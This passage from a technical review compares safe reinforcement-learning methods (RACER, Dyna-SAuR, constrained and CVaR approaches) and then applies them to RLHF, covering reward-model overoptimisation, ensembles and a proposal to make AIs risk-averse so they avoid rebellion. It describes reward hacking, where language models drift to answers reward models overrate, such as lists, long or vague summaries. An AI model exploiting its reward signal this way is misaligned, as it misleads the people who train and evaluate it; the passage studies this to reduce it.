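$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat Z) = \max_b \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i(b) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_b f_i(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_i).$$

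The pooled distribution needs one threshold *b* for all the critics, while each separate CVaR can use the threshold that suits that critic best.

The gap between the average of the critics' CVaRs and the CVaR of their pooled predictions can be zero even when the critics disagree. Suppose one critic predicts 10 or 5 with equal probability and another predicts 10 or −5. Their CVaRs at 0.5 are 5 and −5, which average 0, and the pooled CVaR is also 0. Pooling adds no caution here because the critics agree that half of the outcomes are bad and disagree only about how bad. Stachowicz and Levine point out that such cases exist, but in the distributions they generated at random, the gap closely followed the disagreement.

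RACER also trains each critic to predict a widely spread distribution for actions beyond the car's current limits. The car's speed limit starts low, and the training program adjusts it in whichever direction raises the CVaR. Speeds that the car has never tried have widely spread predictions and therefore a low CVaR. As the car collects data near the limit, the predictions there become narrower and the limit rises. This works only if some mild actions are known to be safe, so it suits a car, which can drive slowly, but not an aeroplane, which stalls if it flies too slowly.

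### Rollovers in training

Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with other algorithms in simulated off-road driving, on a flat plane and on bumpy ground. A rollover ended the episode. The table gives total rollovers during 250,000 training steps and the final policy's speed in metres per second, averaged over five runs. SAC has no specific safety mechanism. The Lagrangian version limits the rate of rollovers, and the safety critic estimates the chance of failure and rejects risky actions.

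| Algorithm | Flat: rollovers | Flat: speed | Bumpy: rollovers | Bumpy: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.9 | 363 | 4.2 |
| SAC with Lagrangian constraint | 273 | 5.9 | 315 | 4.2 |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.9 | 265 | 4.0 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.3 | 445 | 3.9 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 | 100 | 4.6 |
| RACER without epistemic part | 122 | 6.1 | 165 | 4.6 |
| RACER without action limits | 108 | 6.9 | 152 | 4.7 |

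On flat ground, the car with the Lagrangian constraint rolled over about once every 900 steps, and the car with RACER about once every 3,600. RACER was also faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare failures distort an ordinary critic's estimates, so a car that fails less often learns more accurate values. More caution did not always help, because speed fell sharply at CVaR levels of 0.05 and below.

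Without its epistemic part, RACER still achieved about three quarters of its improvement over plain SAC on flat ground, with 165 fewer rollovers instead of 218 fewer. This version kept the distributional critic, CVaR and the widening speed limit. The epistemic part also clearly contributed, since removing it raised the number of rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. The ablation removed the ensemble and the extra spread for untried actions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

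The comparison is also unfair to constrained methods. Neither the Lagrangian agent nor the safety critic pooled an ensemble in this way or started with a low speed limit. A constrained car that began slowly and counted ensemble disagreement as predicted harm might have done far better than 273. The results also don't show that risk aversion is enough by itself. WCSAC limits the CVaR of cost, but its Gaussian critic models only randomness in that cost. WCSAC's training was unstable, and it had more rollovers than plain SAC on bumpy ground.

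The results were less clear on a third task, in which the simulated half-cheetah had to run without falling over. RACER had 11 failures and the Lagrangian method had 80. RACER had 23 failures without its epistemic part and 26 without its action limits, but the full version's count varied by about 12 between runs. WCSAC had only 14 failures because it hardly moved. The planner MPPI had only one, but it did far worse than RACER at driving.

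The trial on a real tenth-scale car was small. Plain SAC, the baseline, had four failures in training, two of them above 2 m/s. RACER had two, both at lower speeds, and its final lap time was 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.9 for SAC. If both algorithms had the same underlying failure rate, six failures would split at least this unevenly 69% of the time. The trial included no constrained method, so it can't show whether constraints or risk aversion works better.

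### Limits on harm that allow for ignorance

Some constrained methods do model epistemic uncertainty. LAMBDA (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) learns a *Bayesian world model*, a posterior over possible models of the environment, and uses it to simulate the policy. It keeps the usual budget on expected cost but applies it to a pessimistic estimate across the plausible models, while using an optimistic estimate for reward. ActSafe, a 2025 successor, uses the same combination to decide where to explore.

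*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler model whose posterior can be computed exactly. The agent crosses a slippery bridge on a grid of 400 squares. It moves as intended 96% of the time and otherwise slips in a random direction. The agent keeps a *Dirichlet distribution* for each action in each square, which is a posterior over the probabilities of the possible next squares. After each move, it updates the distribution for that action and starting square by adding 1 to the count for the square where it landed.

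From these counts the program estimates the mean $\bar\rho$ and the variance *V* of the risk of entering an unsafe square within the next two steps. It allows an action only if

$$\bar\rho + \sqrt{\frac{C}{1-C}\,V} \;\le\; \rho_{\max},$$

where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable risk and *C* is the required confidence. *C* falls towards zero as the agent revisits a square. An ordinary reward learner then chooses among the allowed actions. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

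Suppose the agent stands beside one unsafe square and considers a move away from it. Its counts are 12 for the intended square and 1 for each of the other four, including the unsafe one. The estimated risk for one step is then 1/16, or 6.25%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. At *C* = 0.8, the rule adds a margin of two standard deviations, which raises the figure to 18%. After 84 more moves that all reach the intended square, the estimated risk is 1%, or 3% with the margin. The margin shrinks toward zero as the counts grow, but the limit on risk still applies.

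The table gives results averaged over ten agents for different starting counts. Weak starting knowledge means a count of 12 for the intended move, and strong means a count of 96. Q-learning is a standard method for learning from reward, and here it includes a penalty for failure.

| Starting knowledge | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 500 | 404 | 54 |
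| None | 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 1% | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Strong | 0.33% | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with penalty | – | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

Agents with weak starting knowledge entered an unsafe square about once in 1,000 episodes. They did better than agents with strong and accurate knowledge because they overestimated the risk of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe square. The agents with strong knowledge correctly estimated this risk at 1%, which the limit allowed, so they walked beside unsafe squares and sometimes slipped into them. The agents with weak knowledge estimated it at 6.25% and stayed one square further away.

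Such low failure rates depend on the agent seeing which squares within two steps are unsafe. It also needs separate counts for every action in every square, which rules out a robot with a camera. The result was also fragile. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, agents with weak knowledge and a 1% limit crossed the bridge only about 18 times in 500 episodes and failed about 15 times.

### Staying where the model is reliable

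*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) objects that constrained methods, including ActSafe, ensure safety only on average. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, instead uses a *safety filter*, which checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces it if necessary.

Dyna-SAuR repeats three steps. It first trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state, and marks as reliable the region where their disagreement is below a threshold. It then trains the filter entirely in simulation, using these models. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that is safe and within the reliable region, and a large penalty for failing or leaving that region. Finally, a second policy learns the task in the real environment while the filter corrects its actions. The new data enlarge the reliable region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

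The filter's output sets a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. For a cart that can push with any force from −1 to 1, an output of 0.1 allows pushes of at least −0.8, which is nearly all of them, while an output of 0.9 allows only pushes of at least 0.8. If the task policy proposes a push of 0.3, the filter leaves it unchanged when the output is 0.1 and raises it to 0.8 when the output is 0.9. Training also penalises large outputs so that the filter forbids no more actions than necessary.

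Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a distant goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of ten runs. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart task and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on the walker.

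Another method, Infoprop-Dyna, also learns an ensemble of models and relies on it only where the members agree, but it has no safety mechanism. It earned the highest return but had at least 100 times as many failures as Dyna-SAuR. Measuring uncertainty therefore did little to prevent accidents until the designers connected it to a definition of failure. We still do not know how well the filter would work if it avoided failures but ignored uncertainty. Eisele and colleagues' main ablations changed the form of the boundary, the penalty on large outputs and the choice of starting states, but kept the requirement to stay in the reliable region.

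*BCPPO* is the closest constrained counterpart to RACER because it adds an ensemble to the ordinary Lagrangian method. Five critics predict future cost, and each learns from a random 80% of the examples in every update. The penalty for disagreement, derived from an option-pricing formula, simplifies to a constant (only about 0.002 with the default settings) times the standard deviation of the five predictions. The Lagrange multiplier λ also scales the penalty, so disagreement has no effect when λ is zero. On average, λ was above zero in 14% of policy updates, but on the Ant robot it was above zero in only 0.1%.

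The BCPPO policies were tested after training, under an artificial cost with occasional spikes. On a navigation task, BCPPO had a return of 17.4, close to PPO-Lagrangian's 18.8, while its cost per step in the worst of 20 test episodes averaged 0.17, compared with 2.01 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Hopper, BCPPO's tail cost was also lower, but its return was 773, compared with 3,498. Removing the disagreement penalty shifted the balance between return and tail cost but did not consistently make the tail worse, so little of the difference can be attributed to the ensemble. The study also doesn't count accidents during training, so it can't show how a constrained method with an ensemble would compare with RACER's 69 rollovers.

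### When caution stops the agent from learning

A cautious agent can fail to collect the data it needs to learn. Mitta and colleagues saw this in the agents that started with no knowledge and a risk limit of 1%. The first time such an agent came within sight of an unsafe square, the estimated risk of every action exceeded the limit, so it chose one at random. If that action did not take it closer to danger, the action's estimated risk fell, and the agent chose it again on every later visit. One agent learned to stand still in this way and moved on only when it slipped by chance.

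Despite the strict limit, these agents failed in 28% of their episodes, while agents with equally little knowledge and a limit of 33% failed in 11%. The second group learned to cross the bridge within about 200 episodes and rarely failed after that. More than half of the first group had not found a good route after 1,500 episodes.

McCarthy and colleagues deal with the problem by separating the policy that explores from the policy that the agent is meant to learn. In ORAC, from which OQ-SAC took its shifted actions, the learned policy is averse to high costs from chance, as in WCSAC. The shift, which applies only while the agent collects data, is towards a higher value of

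$$\bigl(\mu_R + \beta_R\,\sigma_R\bigr) - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C .$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the critics' reward predictions, and $\beta_R$ sets the degree of optimism. $\hat Q_C$ is the CVaR of cost, calculated after subtracting a multiple of the critics' disagreement from each predicted quantile. The weight $\bar\lambda$ rises when this optimistic cost estimate exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't.

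Suppose two critics predict tail costs of 3 and 9 for an untried route, and the limit is 5. The predictions have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. An agent that adds the standard deviation to the average treats the cost as 9 and avoids the route. ORAC instead subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 1, it treats the cost as 3 and gives more weight to the reward. LAMBDA would avoid the route, because it is optimistic only about reward.

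McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a small maze with two routes to the goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long one always has a cost of 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route has an average cost of 4.7, which is within the limit of 5, but its CVaR at 0.05 is 20. As expected, an agent with a limit on average cost always learned the short route. WCSAC should have learned the long one, but did so in only 60% of runs, and in only 30% when the chance of a guard was 10%. In the other runs it took neither route. ORAC learned the long route in 100% of runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in 80% when it was 10%.

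McCarthy and colleagues also report that, with the more frequent guard, ORAC learned faster than WCSAC, taking 230,000 steps on average instead of 308,000. But they counted every failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's successful runs must therefore have taken about 180,000 steps on average, so in this setting optimism made success more likely but not faster.

ORAC's advantage was much smaller outside the maze. On PointGoal1, with CVaR at 0.5, ORAC's return was 34.2 and WCSAC's was 33.8, with almost the same costs. On PointButton1, with CVaR at 0.25, ORAC's return was 11.2 and WCSAC's was 10.1, but both exceeded the cost limit of 10, ORAC by more. In a simulated building with occasional power cuts, ORAC had a better return at a slightly higher cost, and both methods stayed within the limit.

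ORAC's results provide little evidence about accidents in training, because McCarthy and colleagues measured the learned policy in separate evaluation runs. They acknowledge that exploration has no safety guarantee. Their approach makes sense in a simulator, where an accident does no damage, and CARL similarly used harmless simulations before moving to a new environment. On a real track, a car that explored optimistically would have to test its predictions by driving, which could cause accidents.

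RACER and Dyna-SAuR take a slower approach that is safer for a real robot. They start in a region the agent knows and expand it from the edge, so each new experience is only slightly unfamiliar. In the cart task, the goal was far outside Dyna-SAuR's initial data, but the reliable region grew until it reached it. In the walker task, which has 17 state variables, the region grew less and the return levelled off. Eisele and colleagues list slow expansion in such large spaces as a limitation. This approach also can't find a good policy if every path to it leads through states that look dangerous.

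### Do ensembles disagree where they are wrong?

Most of these methods use disagreement between models to detect epistemic uncertainty. Dyna-SAuR's filter, for example, protects the real robot only if the models are accurate wherever they agree.

In an early pole-balancing experiment, Radic Webster and Flach (2021, *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*) trained an ensemble of models after deleting all data in which the pole leaned more than six degrees to one side. The models' predictions disagreed more in the deleted region than elsewhere. A planner that penalised disagreement spent less time there, although nothing marked the region as off limits, and it earned less reward. The test used only three runs and a task with four state variables, and the agent didn't learn during the test.

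*BCPPO* includes a more demanding test of its cost critics. The researchers ran 15 trained policies for 300 episodes and compared the critics' disagreement with their errors in predicting future cost. The correlation was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Predictions with the largest tenth of errors had higher disagreement than other predictions in 52% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Disagreement was better at identifying states with cost spikes, at 87%, but only 7 of the 15 policies produced data for this comparison.

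They then retrained the critics without the fifth of the data that had the largest sensor readings. The critics disagreed more about states from the missing part in 75% of comparisons with other states. For critics trained on the same amount of data drawn from the whole dataset, the figure was 59%. Adding random noise to the training targets did not explain the difference. So disagreement did reveal missing data, but it was a poor guide to how wrong the critics were.

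A likely reason is that all five critics in BCPPO train towards the same estimate of future cost. If that estimate is too low, all five learn the same error, so their predictions agree even though they are wrong. Training the critics on the total costs actually observed made disagreement a better guide to error in one of two tests. RACER gives each critic its own target, which should reduce the problem. Dyna-SAuR's models predict the next state, which the agent observes directly, so they don't share an estimated target, though they can still share other errors.

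It is still unclear how well RACER's ensemble recognises danger. Stachowicz and Levine's test with random distributions shows that CVaR falls when critics disagree, but not that trained critics disagree before a rollover. The lower number of rollovers is indirect evidence that they often do, though the earlier test with breast scans gives reason not to expect this of every network. RACER also trains its critics to be uncertain about actions beyond the limit, which gives some protection even if they would not disagree by themselves. This protection covers only unfamiliar actions, so if the car reaches an unfamiliar surface at a permitted speed, it still depends on the critics disagreeing.

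### Does RACER's lead count against constraints?

RACER greatly outperforms the Lagrangian agent, but the two differ in too many ways for this result to show that risk aversion is better than a constraint. Nobody has reported the most useful experiment, which would give both agents the same ensemble and the same gradually increasing speed limit. One would maximise the pooled CVaR of its return, and the other would maximise its average return while keeping the rollovers predicted by the most pessimistic critics within a budget.

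The lowest failure counts come from methods that restrict the agent. Mitta and colleagues cap the probability of entering an unsafe state, and Dyna-SAuR forbids actions that lead to failure or to unreliable predictions. Other factors may explain part of their advantage over ordinary constrained or penalised learning. Mitta's agents in the bridge task could see nearby danger and started with helpful counts, and Dyna-SAuR needed initial data and a definition of failure. The results still show that low failure rates during training don't require an agent that is averse to variation in its return.

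The evidence favours modelling epistemic uncertainty, whether the agent uses constraints or risk aversion. The most direct support comes from RACER's flat-ground ablation, in which changing only the treatment of epistemic uncertainty raised the number of rollovers from 69 to 122. The ablation supports starting with mild actions almost as strongly, since removing the speed limits raised rollovers from 69 to 108. A Lagrangian method could also model epistemic uncertainty and start with mild actions.

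The choice between constraints and risk aversion then depends more on what the designer wants to specify. RACER has no setting for an acceptable number of rollovers. It reduces them as far as the reward and the chosen CVaR level make worthwhile, and Stachowicz and Levine say that a full-scale car would need a true safety constraint. A budget or a risk limit lets the designer state a requirement, but the agent's estimates limit how well it can meet that requirement during training.

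## The same choice in language models trained on learned rewards

Engineers wrote the rewards by hand for most of the robots so far. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question, so developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The reward model uses the same formula that Beuret used for surgeons' comparisons, with rewards in place of costs. The language model is the policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next word or part of a word, and an episode is one answer, which the reward model scores once it is complete.

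For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training maximises the average of

$$G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \kappa \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} .$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the language model in training, and π₀ is the model it started as. The second term, weighted by κ, is the *KL penalty*. Its average grows as the two models' answers diverge.

### Why the reward model's ignorance matters most

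Chance plays a smaller part here than on a road, where a car can hit a patch of black ice. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. Randomness comes from users' prompts and from the model's sampling of words, which a developer can switch off. Human raters also disagree with one another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts their typical rate of agreement at 60 to 75%.

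Epistemic uncertainty in the reward model is more dangerous because training favours answers that the model overrates. Suppose it scores 99 answers in 100 correctly and rates the other one far too highly. A single generated answer has a 1% chance of being overrated. If a developer instead uses *best-of-n sampling*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping an overrated answer rises to 63% with 100 answers and almost 100% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many small updates, and it also moves the language model towards answers unlike those that people compared.

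Researchers measure the damage with a method from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels the data used to train smaller reward models. When a language model trains on a small model's score, the gold score rises and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. This is *overoptimisation*, a form of *reward hacking*. The method doesn't measure any gap between the labels people give and what they want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, still lists designing objectives that withstand such errors among the field's most important open problems.

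### A separate cost for harmful answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the constrained approach to language models. Raters ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which gives the learned cost a meaningful reference point that Beuret's lacks.

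Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and adjusted the penalty with a Lagrangian multiplier. Limiting the average weakens the requirement more here than in Safety Gym, because these costs can be negative. Nine answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero.

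Over three rounds of training that started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, the share of answers that raters flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's helpfulness rating from human comparisons rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. Each round also added new human data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had designed to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement.

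A closer test of the constraint compared one round of Safe RLHF with training under seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, none of the fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as Safe RLHF did. In theory, the right fixed weight should allow the same best trade-off, so the advantage probably came from adjusting the weight during training, or from the right weight falling between those tested. Raters also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but on only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

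The cost model is the weak point. It classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the later two, after harder prompts were added. The multiplier responds to the cost model's average output, so it can't correct for harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

Later work has mostly changed the constraint or how training enforces it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that requires safety with high confidence, and RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that also take images as input.

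### A limit on how far to trust each reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use constraints for a different purpose in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They limit the reward itself, because beyond a certain point, which they call the *proxy point*, a high score is no longer evidence of quality.

One experiment used two rewards to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Maximising either reward alone first raised and then lowered an independent measure of quality. Because the rewards were correlated, the best combination of scores differed from the scores at which quality peaked for each reward alone. One version of the method keeps the model as close as possible to its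 original behaviour while requiring each reward's average to equal its score in that best combination, called its proxy point. Lagrange multipliers set the weight on each reward.

Moskovitz and colleagues report better quality scores with this approach. It is a sensible way to use a budget against epistemic uncertainty, but finding the proxy points requires measuring true quality, and they used other automatic metrics in place of human judgments. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a learned reward model as a baseline, repeating the search several times and using the most conservative proxy point.

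### CVaR over sampled answers

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object that a limit on average harm lets good answers offset bad ones. Their method generates a batch of answers to different prompts and trains on those with the lowest returns, which approximates maximising CVaR. Training starts on the whole batch and the selection gradually shrinks, so that the model also learns from successes.

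Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with the CVaR method, although results varied widely across the three runs of each method. The CVaR method also reduced toxicity more than ordinary RLHF did on two sets of hostile prompts, but the model became slightly worse at predicting normal text. Because these scores are averages over difficult prompts, they are stronger evidence that the method handles those prompts better than that it prevents rare bad answers to ordinary prompts. They didn't compare their method with Safe RLHF.

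In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues apply CVaR to the possible answers to each prompt. Their language model receives the risk level as an input, so a user can change the level without retraining. The table compares this adjustable model with two models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at fixed risk levels. All three started from Pythia-70M, a very small model. Higher scores are better.

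| Task | Answers in the average | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.9 | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Harmlessness | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Training at a CVaR level of 0.1 clearly improved the worst answers on harmlessness. On reviews, it seems to have improved the worst answers but lowered the broader average somewhat, though the standard deviations there were about 0.25. These results are better evidence for CVaR than those from the robot navigation tasks. However, the harmlessness task scored only harmlessness, not how useful the answers were.

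It is surprising that the risk level mattered at all, because a perfectly trained model would be the same at every level. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution of the ordinary RLHF problem,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into *G* gives κ ln *Z*(*x*), which doesn't depend on the answer. Under the best ordinary policy, every answer to a prompt therefore has the same penalised reward, and its CVaR equals its average. No policy can do better, since CVaR never exceeds the average and this is the highest possible average. The same policy is also optimal when the tail covers prompts as well as answers. So the differences in the table must come from imperfect training or the small model's limited capacity.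 CVaR changes which answers training concentrates on, and this can be useful, but it doesn't change the ideal solution.

CVaR also depends on the reward model giving bad answers low scores. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are harmful, but the reward model gives them the five highest scores. Training on the ten lowest-scoring answers would miss all five. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is possible with learned scores. As a partial check, they had a separate language model judge safety, and it rated the adjustable model safer than the untrained one in every comparison.

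Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026) uses "risk-averse" in another sense. It suggests training AIs to prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that an AI with the wrong goals would rather accept a small payment than gamble on a rebellion. It recommends the utility function 1 − e<sup>−αw</sup>, where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets its risk aversion. With α = 0.01, the AI values a 51% chance of being paid about $394 more than a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Entropic risk uses the same exponential, but the proposal applies it to an AI's preferences over its own gains, not to estimates of how harmful an answer is or how far to trust a reward model.

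### Penalising disagreement between reward models

To address ignorance directly, Coste and colleagues train an ensemble of five reward models from the same pretrained language model and combine their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple *k* of the variance.

Suppose four reward models score one answer 8 and the fifth scores it 1, while all five score another answer 6. The first answer has the higher average, 6.6 to 6. It loses under both cautious rules, by 1 to 6 on the lowest score and by about 2.7 to 6 with a variance penalty of *k* = 0.5.

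They tested these rules with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a language model of 1.4 billion and, in the main experiments, ensemble members of 44 million each. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Neither cautious rule overoptimised, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

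With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing the quality of the answers. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the answers noticeably worse.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of entropic risk, applied to the spread of possible rewards for one answer. Entropic risk gives the average when there is almost no risk aversion and the lowest score when risk aversion is unlimited. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, it matches the variance penalty rule exactly. Otherwise the variance penalty can be too harsh. With *k* = 1, the penalty gives the answer with four scores of 8 and one of 1 a value of −1.2, which is lower than any of its five scores, while the matching entropic formula gives 1.8. Their paper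 is purely theoretical, and they stress that the formula is only as good as the uncertainty estimate it starts from.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

The random labelling errors in Coste and colleagues' test didn't favour any particular kind of answer. Real reward models can share a bias, and a shared bias doesn't make their scores differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) looked for such biases using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models per task, which gave 25 for each size.

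The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed about new answers. Two models with different pretraining chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time, so ensembles with varied pretraining were the most useful. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, judged by a larger reward model, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

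The plain average usually did as well as the cautious rules, and taking the lowest score did worse overall. So much of the benefit seems to come from cancelling independent errors rather than from caution about disagreement.

Ensembles did not cancel the errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the human data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half were. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show high uncertainty about borderline cases but too little about answers far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. BCPPO's cost critics had a similar fault in control tasks.

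*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) confirms this mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward. That policy is right if the members' errors cancel, but if the members share a bias, adding more of them only makes the policy fit the bias more closely.

Recent methods try to improve on ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of an uncertainty range from a model's errors on held-out examples, and gives uncertain scores less influence on training. It reports less reward hacking on three datasets. However, the usual guarantee for such ranges covers only answers similar to the held-out ones, and training moves the language model away from those. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting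 for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement among raters to separate the model's ignorance from noise in the labels. This method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but it was tested in simulated control and decision tasks, not in language models.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a way to make a reward model pessimistic without an ensemble. The method repeatedly finds answers that the reward model scores highly and trains it to lower those scores while still fitting the human comparisons. Because the method searches for errors where the language model would exploit them, it could catch a mistake that every member of an ensemble shares. Without new human judgements, however, it can't distinguish an overrated answer from one that really is better.

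Collecting new human judgements is the most direct way to reduce epistemic uncertainty, and Safe RLHF did so in each of its three rounds. People rated answers from the latest language model, so the reward and cost models learned from the kinds of answer it had begun to give. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles learned from a fixed set of comparisons. If raters had seen the growing number of lists, they could have marked down the unhelpful ones, although this wouldn't correct a bias that the raters share.
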